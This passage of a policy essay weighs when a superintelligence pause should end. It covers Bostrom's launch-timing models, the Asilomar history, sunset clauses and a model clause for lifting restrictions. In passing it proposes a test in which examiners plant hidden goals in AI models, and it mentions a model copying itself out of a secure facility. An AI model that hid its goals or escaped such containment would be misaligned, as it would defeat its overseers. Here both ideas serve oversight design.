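where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* measures safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent of itself each year, *r* is about 0.105. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the expression in brackets comes to about 1.07 and the best wait is eight months. If the expression is 1 or less, people do best to launch at once.

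| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31 years |
| 10 percent | Launch at once | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The 31 years in the first row corrects a misprint in the paper, which a reader found by rerunning the formula.

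Most of the waits in the model are short because a high death rate offsets the benefits of research. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk reaches about 19 percent, however high it was to begin with. At that point, another year of research would improve the chance of a successful launch by a little over 2 percent, but about 2.5 percent of people would die before seeing it. The longest waits occur when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow, because very fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, while very slow research achieves too little to justify waiting.

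Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, which changes the best wait from eight months but keeps it short. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, centuries of extra life count for less and the best wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If, in addition, extra years become less valuable the more of them a person has, the best wait is 1.1 years, and the launch still carries a risk of about 18 percent.

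### Why Bostrom wants the pause to come late

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can test that system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. If the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 percent. If the starting risk is 80 percent or more, the best pause is 6.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 2 percent.

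In many of these scenarios, people now alive would gain if developers reached that stage sooner and then paused. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on developers being able to study a nearly finished superintelligence without losing control of it, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider very unlikely. If they are right, developers may not be able to do a burst of safe research at that late stage, and they would have to pause earlier.

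With safety tests, the question would become which results justify a launch rather than how many years to wait. In the scenario above, when nobody knows the starting risk, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In a scenario where the middle years of research go faster, tests shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk, because developers can launch early when the results are good.

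Better medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that fifty years of waiting would then lead to no more deaths among them than ten years would now. Specialized medical AI of the kind Aguirre wants to permit could therefore make a long pause much easier to justify, even to someone who cares only about people now alive.

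The best launch date also differs from person to person, and is earlier for the old and the sick. Bostrom adds that people with hard lives have less to lose from a failed launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier date.

### Objections from Haggstrom and forum readers

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom first objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, who were central to his earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and calls it a limit on the analysis. Haggstrom thinks this caveat lets Bostrom recommend haste and then deny having done so.

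Bostrom answered the same complaint on the forum LessWrong. He thinks this may be one part of a reasonable moral view, but he would not call it the correct view or the one he holds all things considered. He also thinks philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies. His paper states that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

One forum critic replied that a society that reasoned this way would have gambled its whole future on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom countered that real governments have even narrower concerns, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people in future millennia. The critic pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, where governments plan generations ahead. Bostrom seems right that governments spend far more on living voters. But the model gives no weight to whether future people exist at all,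 which is very different from caring less about them.

Even a little concern for the future makes the recommended wait much longer. Another reader reran the model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy dropped from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of killing everyone fell from about 19 percent to 6. This weakens the case for haste more than any dispute about the 1,400 years, because it shows that people now alive would lose fairly little by waiting much longer than the model recommends.

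Haggstrom's second objection is that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Carlsmith similarly argues that if the model described people's interests correctly, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, yet hardly anyone is, and it isn't clear that they are making a mistake.

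Bostrom does consider one such preference, concern for relatives. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but a grandson may want an earlier one for his grandmother's sake, so Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This argument works only for relatives who are already alive.

A third objection concerns consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches. Bostrom's paper does not discuss this, but in the forum discussion he drew a comparison with surgery, where the patient makes the final decision and can still use an analysis of the risks. The comparison fails because a patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life. A ban also raises a problem of consent, since a dying man who wants the launch has not agreed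 to wait.

One reader compared two launches, one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and one certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the survivors very long lives. Bostrom's simplest rule treats them alike, but almost anyone would find the second monstrous. Bostrom replied that the rule only determines whether a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people and letting technology advance, and that the second launch would have far more unequal results.

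### From individual lives to humanity's survival

Bostrom left the interests of humanity as a whole for later work, but he cites a minimal model of them by Binder (2021). It assumes that humanity has a good future if it survives the wait and the launch then succeeds. If the background risk of catastrophe is *m* a year, the chance of a good future after waiting *t* years is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*)

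where *p* is the AI risk at the time of the launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. If AI risk falls at a steady rate *r*, the best moment to launch is when

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*)

This model considers only whether civilization survives the wait, not whether individuals die during it. Civilizations end much less often than people die, so the best wait is much longer.

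Carlsmith roughly estimates the yearly risk of death for people now alive and the yearly risk to civilization from causes other than AI. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. For civilization, he rounds Ord's estimate of about 6 percent a century up to 10, which gives 0.1 percent a year. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether the decision is made for humanity or for people now alive. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

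Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is much too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but much of the world's population is young, and most of those deaths will come late. With Carlsmith's rate of 0.75 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The lower rate is much closer to the truth for a wait of about a decade, though it would be too low for a wait of half a century, because people now alive would grow old. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend partly on simplifying when people die and partly on leaving out future generations.

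A government may see the risks differently from humanity as a whole. Suppose it feared a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war, and AI risk fell by a tenth each year. Under the same formula, it should launch the AI when the AI risk reached almost 9 percent. Humanity, with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of destruction, should wait until the AI risk was just under 1 percent.

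### Growth against risk

Background risk may not stay at 0.1 percent during a long pause. It could rise as dangerous biological tools spread, or fall as societies become richer and spend more on safety. Economists have studied how growth and risk affect each other, but most of their models treat AI very simply.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, the economist behind the "Empty Planet" scenario, asks how much danger people should accept for faster growth. As Bostrom summarizes it, Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

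People who already live comfortably have little reason to risk extinction for more goods if extra income loses value quickly as they get richer. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and 1 percent more income adds 0.01 units. If every further 1 percent is worth the same, making everyone 50 times richer adds about 3.9 units, and people should accept up to a 39 percent chance of extinction for it. If each doubling of income instead halves the value of the next 1 percent, no amount of money can add more than 1 unit, and the highest acceptable risk is about 14 percent.

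The case for haste depends more on medicine than on wealth, because an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year, even to a rich person. If the AI also doubled everyone's lifespan, the 14 percent would rise to about 57 percent. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), later revised with Philip Trammell, gives a safety reason to want faster growth. In its model, humanity is in a dangerous period because it can build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value extra goods less and staying alive more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Faster growth can raise the danger in the short run but still improve humanity's chance of long-term survival by shortening the dangerous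 period.

Suppose societies will protect themselves properly once they are four times as rich as today, and that until then they face a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. With no growth, the dangerous period never ends. At 2 percent growth it lasts 70 years and carries a total risk of about 13 percent. At 4 percent growth it lasts 35 years and the total risk is about 7 percent, but this advantage disappears if faster growth doubles the yearly risk.

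This is a good argument against stopping growth in general, but a weaker one against pausing AI. If much of the danger comes from AI itself, a society might do better to get rich by other means first and build superintelligence when it can spend more on safety. Growth would have to continue during the pause, which seems plausible for several decades but less certain over centuries if the number of researchers shrinks.

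The philosopher William MacAskill worries about those centuries. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is. A society that had stopped advancing in the 1920s would have kept burning coal and oil without inventing good alternatives. One that stopped now would have nuclear weapons and increasingly cheap biotechnology, perhaps without adequate defenses against either. He is concerned about a stall in technology generally, so his argument applies to an AI ban only if the ban also holds back those defenses.

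### A worked example with a ban that might not end

None of these models includes a yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent. The following example adds one, using illustrative figures that do not come from the papers. AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The background risk is 0.1 percent a year. The aim is to maximize the chance that humanity survives the wait and then launches AI successfully.

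If the ban has no chance of becoming permanent, under the formula it is best to launch when AI risk has fallen to 0.94 percent, which takes 29 years. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the ban becomes permanent, and this would be as bad as extinction, that chance adds to the background risk, raising it to about 1.1 percent a year. It is then best to launch at an AI risk of 9.5 percent, after about 7 years.

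| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Chance of a good future if the ban is sure to end | With a 1 percent yearly chance of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 7 | 10 percent | 90 percent | 84 percent |
| 15 | 4 percent | 94 percent | 81 percent |
| 29 | 1 percent | 96 percent | 72 percent |
| 60 | Under 0.1 percent | 94 percent | 52 percent |

If the ban is sure to end, waiting too long does little harm, because the chance of a good future is almost the same after a 60-year wait as after a 15-year one. If the ban might become permanent, waiting more than about 17 years is worse than launching at once. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a thirty-year pause if only one of them trusts governments to lift it.

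The answer also depends on how fast research reduces AI risk. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year in relative terms, the best wait would be 79 years under a ban that was sure to end, but launching at once would be best if the ban had a 1 percent chance each year of becoming permanent. With research as fast as in the main example, launching at once would be best only if that chance exceeded about 2.5 percent a year.

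It is crude to assume that the chance of a pause becoming permanent is the same every year, since a pause probably gets harder to lift the longer it lasts. Past moratoria do not provide a yearly figure for this chance, and 1 percent could easily be several times too high or too low.

### The break-even chance of permanence

Some people would consider a future without superintelligence far better than extinction. Let *s* be the share of a good future's value that a permanently stagnant one would keep, from 0 if it would be as bad as extinction to 1 if nothing would be lost. Let *p*₀ be the AI risk without a pause, *p*₁ the risk after one, and *q* the chance that the pause never ends. Ignoring background risk, launching now is worth 1 − *p*₀ on average. Pausing is worth

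*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*₁)

since the world either gets stuck or launches with the lower risk. Setting the two equal and solving for *q* gives the break-even chance of permanence:

*q* = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁ − *s*)

Pausing is better than launching now if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below a break-even level. If stagnation is as bad as extinction, the break-even level for a pause that cuts the risk from 20 percent to 10 is 0.1/0.9, the 11 percent found earlier. If a stagnant future would keep half the value of a successful launch, the level is 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent. If it would keep 80 percent or more, even a ban that was certain to be permanent would be no worse than launching now.

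The formula gives the same result as the table. If a pause has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming permanent, the chance over 7 years is about 7 percent, which is below the break-even chance of about 11 percent for a pause that roughly halves the risk. Over 29 years the chance is 25 percent, which is above the break-even chance of about 19 percent for a pause that cuts the risk from 20 percent to 1 percent, so the longer pause is not worth it. If stagnation keeps half the value, the best wait in the main example grows from 7 years to about 13.

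Much of the disagreement over permanent bans is about the value of *s*. Bostrom's early work on astronomical waste implies a value close to 0, while Heninger and Joy would presumably put it much higher. No safety test or historical record can settle this, but people who state their value of *s* can work out how much risk of a ban becoming permanent they should accept.

### Option value when both choices are hard to undo

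In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published what became economists' standard argument for waiting under uncertainty. They considered projects that cause permanent damage, such as a development that ruins a natural area. If people will know more later about what the area is worth, keeping it intact has an extra "option value", because they can still choose either way. Comparing average costs and benefits as if people had to decide now leaves out this value.

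For example, suppose a dam would bring a benefit of 10 if the valley is ordinary and a loss of 6 if it holds a rare species, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth 2 on average. If a one-year survey would settle the question at a cost of 1, it is better to wait. Half the time the survey finds no rare species and the dam brings 10, and otherwise nobody builds it, so waiting is worth 5 − 1, or 4, on average.

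The argument works because waiting leaves both choices open. If engineers could drain the reservoir cheaply and restore the valley, they could build first and learn afterwards. If a year's delay meant losing the permit forever, waiting would also close off a choice.

Launching a superintelligence that nobody can switch off would be irreversible, but a ban can also become hard to undo. Option value therefore favors waiting only while the ban is easier to undo than the launch, and this advantage shrinks the longer the ban lasts. If the ban became as hard to undo as the launch, option value would favor neither, and the choice would depend on which mistake was worse.

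The information gained during a pause must also be able to change what people do. Suppose a pause would show for certain whether a planned superintelligence would kill everyone, and there is a 20 percent chance that it would. If researchers could then fix the design, the information would be extremely valuable. If they could not, the only alternative would be never to launch it, and someone who thought that was as bad as extinction would gain nothing from the information. If never launching were instead half as good as the best outcome (*s* = 0.5), the same information would raise the expected value of the future from 80 percent to 90 percent of the best outcome, provided governments could lift the pause if the system proved safe.

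A developer can release a limited model to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This provides information while leaving the developer free to launch fully or wait. A limited release is easier to reverse than a full launch and less likely to end in stagnation than a worldwide ban, but it stops being a safe way to learn once a model is capable enough to prevent its own withdrawal.

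## How to design restrictions that can be lifted

In the 1970s, biologists stopped promising research with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) because they feared a catastrophe. They later chose to restart the research.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and colleagues asked Berg what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. He postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues published a simple way of moving genes into bacteria, so many laboratories could now do such work.

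In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. As far as anyone knows, scientists did put off the experiments.

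About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They knew little more about the danger than they had in July 1974, so they sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched each class with precautions, rather than trying to settle whether the work was safe. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. After a seven-month pause, most work could resume on those terms, while a few experiments, including those with genes from very dangerous microbes, stayed off limits.

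The NIH issued strict guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976 and loosened them as evidence came in. In 1977 infectious-disease experts concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a germ that causes epidemics. NIH scientists tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH first loosened the guidelines in 1978 and did so several more times, until most experiments needed no special approval. By 1982 diabetics could inject human insulin made by bacteria.

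The biologists had waited only for precautions that most of them thought adequate, not for proof of safety. Their letter covered a narrow set of experiments and called a meeting to reconsider them. The NIH could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress, and its own scientists studied the dangers that had worried people. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the research in 1977 and passed none. A law passed at the height of the alarm would probably have been harder to loosen than the guidelines.

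The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own three-month moratorium on the riskier work in 1976 and extended it once. A board of local residents heard both sides for months and recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977. Ordinary citizens can therefore judge whether to end a technical restriction, at least when they have enough time.

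### Why an AI pause may be harder to end

Berg and his colleagues wanted to get back to work, whereas some supporters of an AI pause would be content if it never ended. The biologists could also safely test for the danger they feared. If the mouse experiment had gone badly, some mice in a secure laboratory would have developed tumors. Researchers can study weak AI systems just as safely, but a system too weak to escape may reveal little about how a superintelligence would behave.

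Rivalry was also milder then. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly starting a program to turn the same methods into weapons, and Western governments learned the program's scale only much later. Discovering a similar secret program could end an AI pause at once.

The biologists were lucky that the danger turned out to be small. If the results had been ambiguous, the strict guidelines might have lasted much longer. The data may also explain only part of the change, since the historian Susan Wright has argued that lobbying by scientists and commercial competition did much to loosen the rules.

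### What expiry dates do

A sunset clause makes a restriction expire unless its supporters win a vote each time it comes up for renewal, so opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws suit problems that legislators expect to understand better later, because they can act early and then decide again. Rebecca Kysar, who studied expiring provisions in the American tax code, was more critical, arguing that they gave lawmakers repeated chances to raise money from groups that wanted a renewal. A temporary AI pause would probably attract such money from both supporters and opponents of renewal.

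After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its sections to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, sometimes for only a few months, with few changes until 2015. By then Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that the government was using one of the two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that practice when it renewed them. Both lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on another extension.

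The expiry dates eventually forced a serious review, but only after a leak showed the public what Congress was renewing. An AI pause that relied on classified tests would have the same weakness. Expiry dates worked less well in Britain, where Parliament regularly renewed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 and passed several new versions of it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001.

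A sunset clause can also end a rule too early. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. In 2004 about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban, and President George W. Bush said he would sign an extension. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach an extension to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill, and the ban lapsed. A study for the Justice Department that year could not show that the ban had reduced gun violence, partly because the law had exempted millions of magazines already in circulation. Ten years wasn't long enough to settle whether the country needed the ban, and people still dispute it.

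American rules for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists are a clearer case. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend them in July 2023, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the rules expired. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites, although hardly anyone in Congress wanted this.

Treaties can have renewal dates too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet 25 years after it took effect and extend it either forever or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to end it. Some countries without nuclear weapons wanted fixed periods, because they could then demand progress on disarmament at every renewal. In 1995 the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and complete a ban on nuclear tests, and the members made the treaty permanent without a vote. Countries finished negotiating the test ban a year later, but it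 has not taken effect because some of the required governments have not ratified it.

Making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent probably helped stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also eliminated all later renewal dates. An AI treaty could avoid this by allowing only extensions of fixed length.

An indefinite term doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last, either. As Scher and colleagues point out, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, yet the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer comply. It would be bad for an AI pause to end this way, because the danger would be no smaller and both sides would be racing.

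Suppose an AI pause had to be renewed every three years and the world needed it for 30 years. The table shows how likely the pause would be to last 30 years and 99 years.

| Chance of renewal each time | Lasts at least 30 years | Lasts at least 99 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 39 percent | 3 percent |
| 98 percent | 83 percent | 52 percent |
| 98 percent for the first 30 years, 50 percent afterwards | 83 percent | Practically zero |

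If legislators often refuse to renew the pause, it will probably end while AI is still dangerous. If they renew out of habit, the pause has an even chance of lasting a century. Everyone should want the case in the last row, but it requires legislators to notice when the danger has fallen.

### Tests that somebody can pass

Exit criteria are supposed to establish when a restriction should be lifted. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Neither condition has a numerical threshold. If 80 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and 20 percent expected it to kill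 everyone, one side could claim that a consensus existed and the other could deny it.

Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several conditions for lifting MIRI's treaty. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems and an established consensus that their methods work. Lifting the treaty would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. World leaders might also want unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability addressed first.

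Each of the seven conditions is sensible, but long lists are hard to satisfy. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met within 30 years, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all seven would be 21 percent. Progress on one would probably help with others, so the chance should be higher than that. Still, a government that wants to be able to lift a ban should keep the list short and deal with unemployment through other laws.

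A measurable criterion could be a test in which examiners secretly train unwanted goals into 100 AI models, mix them with 100 ordinary ones, and ask researchers to tell them apart. The researchers' detection method passes if it catches at least 95 of the altered models and wrongly flags no more than five of the ordinary ones. On the first requirement alone, a method that catches 98 percent of hidden goals on average would pass about 98 percent of the time, while one that catches 90 percent would pass about 6 percent of the time.

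The number of attempts also matters. If 20 teams entered methods that each caught 90 percent, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be about 70 percent. Requiring the winner to pass again on a fresh set of models would cut the chance to about 6 percent.

Passing the test would not prove that a superintelligence was safe. Goals that examiners plant may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, and researchers may get better at the test but not at the real problem. Examiners would have to keep changing the test and repeat it on stronger models, much as in Carlsmith's staged approvals. But anyone could see whether a method had passed, which is not true of the Statement's criteria.

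A restriction is easier to lift if the people who judge how dangerous a system is are not the ones who decide how much danger to accept. Scientists can test the system, but they have no special authority to decide whether a 1 percent risk to everyone is worth taking. Elected governments, or a citizens' board like the one in Cambridge, should therefore set the pass mark before the test. If they set it after seeing the results, opponents of lifting the ban can always raise the mark.

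### Keeping a restart possible

Narrow restrictions leave less to undo. MIRI's draft treaty allows uses such as self-driving cars, though Scher and colleagues admit that its definition of AI may be too broad. Under the treaty, training runs with more than 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list. This is safer than listing forbidden techniques, because someone might invent a dangerous method that wasn't on the list, but it also keeps every new technique out of those runs until officials approve it, including techniques that would make AI safer.

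A halt also has to leave researchers something to study. The treaty would prohibit using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, required. People could keep using older, larger models but could retrain them only lightly. Alignment researchers could therefore examine no systems stronger than those that existed when the treaty began. If the hard problems appear only in more capable systems, as MIRI expects, researchers would struggle to build the track record that might end the halt.

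Existing chips raise a harder problem. Scher and colleagues would move them into monitored facilities and keep using them. They consider the objection that a country could then break the treaty quickly, and they accept that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. A lawful restart after dismantling would presumably take just as long. Measures that speed up a lawful restart generally also speed up cheating, so governments that want a reversible ban have to trust their inspectors more.

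Skills are cheaper to preserve. The International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge. Scher and colleagues mention it as a model for keeping AI researchers out of secret projects. A similar program could also pay them to work on alignment, so that a government that later wanted to resume AI development would still have people who understood the technology.

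The right to withdraw from a treaty can be a country's last way out of a restriction that has outlived its purpose, as it was for Japan when it left the whaling commission. In MIRI's draft treaty, this right is mostly nominal. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and spend that year handing over or disabling its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

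This follows from MIRI's view that a superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. But it leaves amendment as the only realistic legal way to end the halt, and every member of the treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would have to agree to an amendment. Either could keep the ban in force by refusing. A country that was behind in AI might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

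The draft handles emergencies better. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This makes a regulatory ratchet less likely, because a scare alone could tighten the rules for only a month.

### Pacing instead of pausing

Much of the debate in late 2026 is about "pacing" AI, which means controlling how fast it advances without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks pacing avoids the mistake of halting and then resuming in a worse position, but complains that no one knows what it would involve.

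The best-known statement of this idea is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that its signatories included senior executives, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 names by early August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they wanted mechanisms for later use, not a slowdown now. There is no restriction to lift yet, but the people who build those mechanisms could decide at the same time how a slowdown would end.

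In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a five-part law that includes risk assessments and outside testing. The part most like a timed restriction is a waiting period, whose terms Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait "substantially". The government could also block models that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process.

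The table compares these proposals.

| Proposal | Duration | Exit criterion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Indefinite | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Nobody named |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Still open, with several suggested conditions | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
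| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | None, since it asks only for tools | None | Left to a future international effort |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model, which an agency could extend | The time runs out | Nobody has to act for the wait to end, but an agency decides on extensions |

Amodei's waiting period is the least likely of these restrictions to become permanent, because it ends without anyone's approval. It would also delay superintelligence only briefly, because developers would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation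 of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock put its effect at 37 days if developers kept it up. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop.

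If the waiting period can grow, it could keep getting longer and never get shorter. Suppose an agency doubled a 60-day wait after each serious incident. After five incidents, the wait would be more than five years, which would work much like a ban. A legal maximum would prevent this, or each extension could lapse after a year unless the agency justified it again.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, a position Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This would protect the public if Congress let a federal rule lapse. But an expiry date in the federal law then couldn't guarantee an end to the restriction, because a large state could keep its own version.

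OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes their view that these limits can change as confidence in safety techniques increases "and as human capabilities grow". The limits could therefore loosen if people became more capable, even if alignment research stalled. Adjusting them this way would require a way to measure both human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques.

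### Nineteen days in June

The United States has already lifted one sharp restriction on frontier AI, the export controls that kept two Anthropic models off the market from June 12 to July 1, 2026.

The order was easy to reverse for several reasons. One department had issued it under powers it already held, so it could lift the order without Congress. The order affected two finished products, and Anthropic still had the models, chips and staff. Anthropic's customers also knew exactly what they had lost.

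The episode has serious faults as a model for future restrictions. The government had published no criterion for lifting the order, so other developers could not learn from the episode what they would have to do to get a restriction lifted. An administration that can lift a restriction in 19 days for good reasons can also do so because a company has offered it a favor. The order also stopped people from using models that already existed, whereas a halt to training would take longer to undo because a developer would still have to build the model afterwards.

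### A model clause

The following clause for a national law combines several of these features. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. Nobody may train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The limit runs for three years.
2. Before it expires, independent examiners run the hidden-goals test and publish the results. Money for the tests is set aside when the law passes.
3. If a method passes twice, the limit rises tenfold at the end of the term, unless the legislature votes to stop it. A new three-year term then begins, with a new test on larger models.
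4. If every method fails, the limit continues for three years, unless the legislature votes to lift it.
5. If the examiners publish no result, the limit continues for one year and then triples, unless the legislature votes to keep it for another three.
6. In an emergency the regulator may lower the limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the legislature approves it.

If a method catches 97 of the hidden goals in the third year and 96 in the repeat, the limit on training rises to 10²⁷ operations without a vote. People who object to AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, can still try to keep the old limit, but they have to win a majority openly. In a treaty between the United States and China, neither country could stop the increase without the other's agreement.

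If the best method catches only 60 of the 100 goals, the old limit stays in place. A deadlocked legislature can't let it lapse by accident, as Congress did with the chemical rules. If examiners find a model that can copy itself out of a secure facility, the regulator can lower the limit the same day.

A long run of failures could still make the ban last a century. The legislature could guard against this by requiring a vote after, say, the fifth failure in a row. Someone who thinks stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction would want that vote. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably would not, since they would take five failures as evidence that alignment is as hard as they feared.

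Most proposals overlook the case in which no news arrives, perhaps because the examiners disagree about the test or everyone loses interest. Under this clause, the limit would then triple every four years, reaching 243 times its original level after 20 years. Better algorithms would loosen it further, and if they improved twentyfold per decade, the effective limit would rise about tenfold every four years. A forgotten ban would therefore loosen in steps, and legislators alarmed by one increase could still vote to stop the next.
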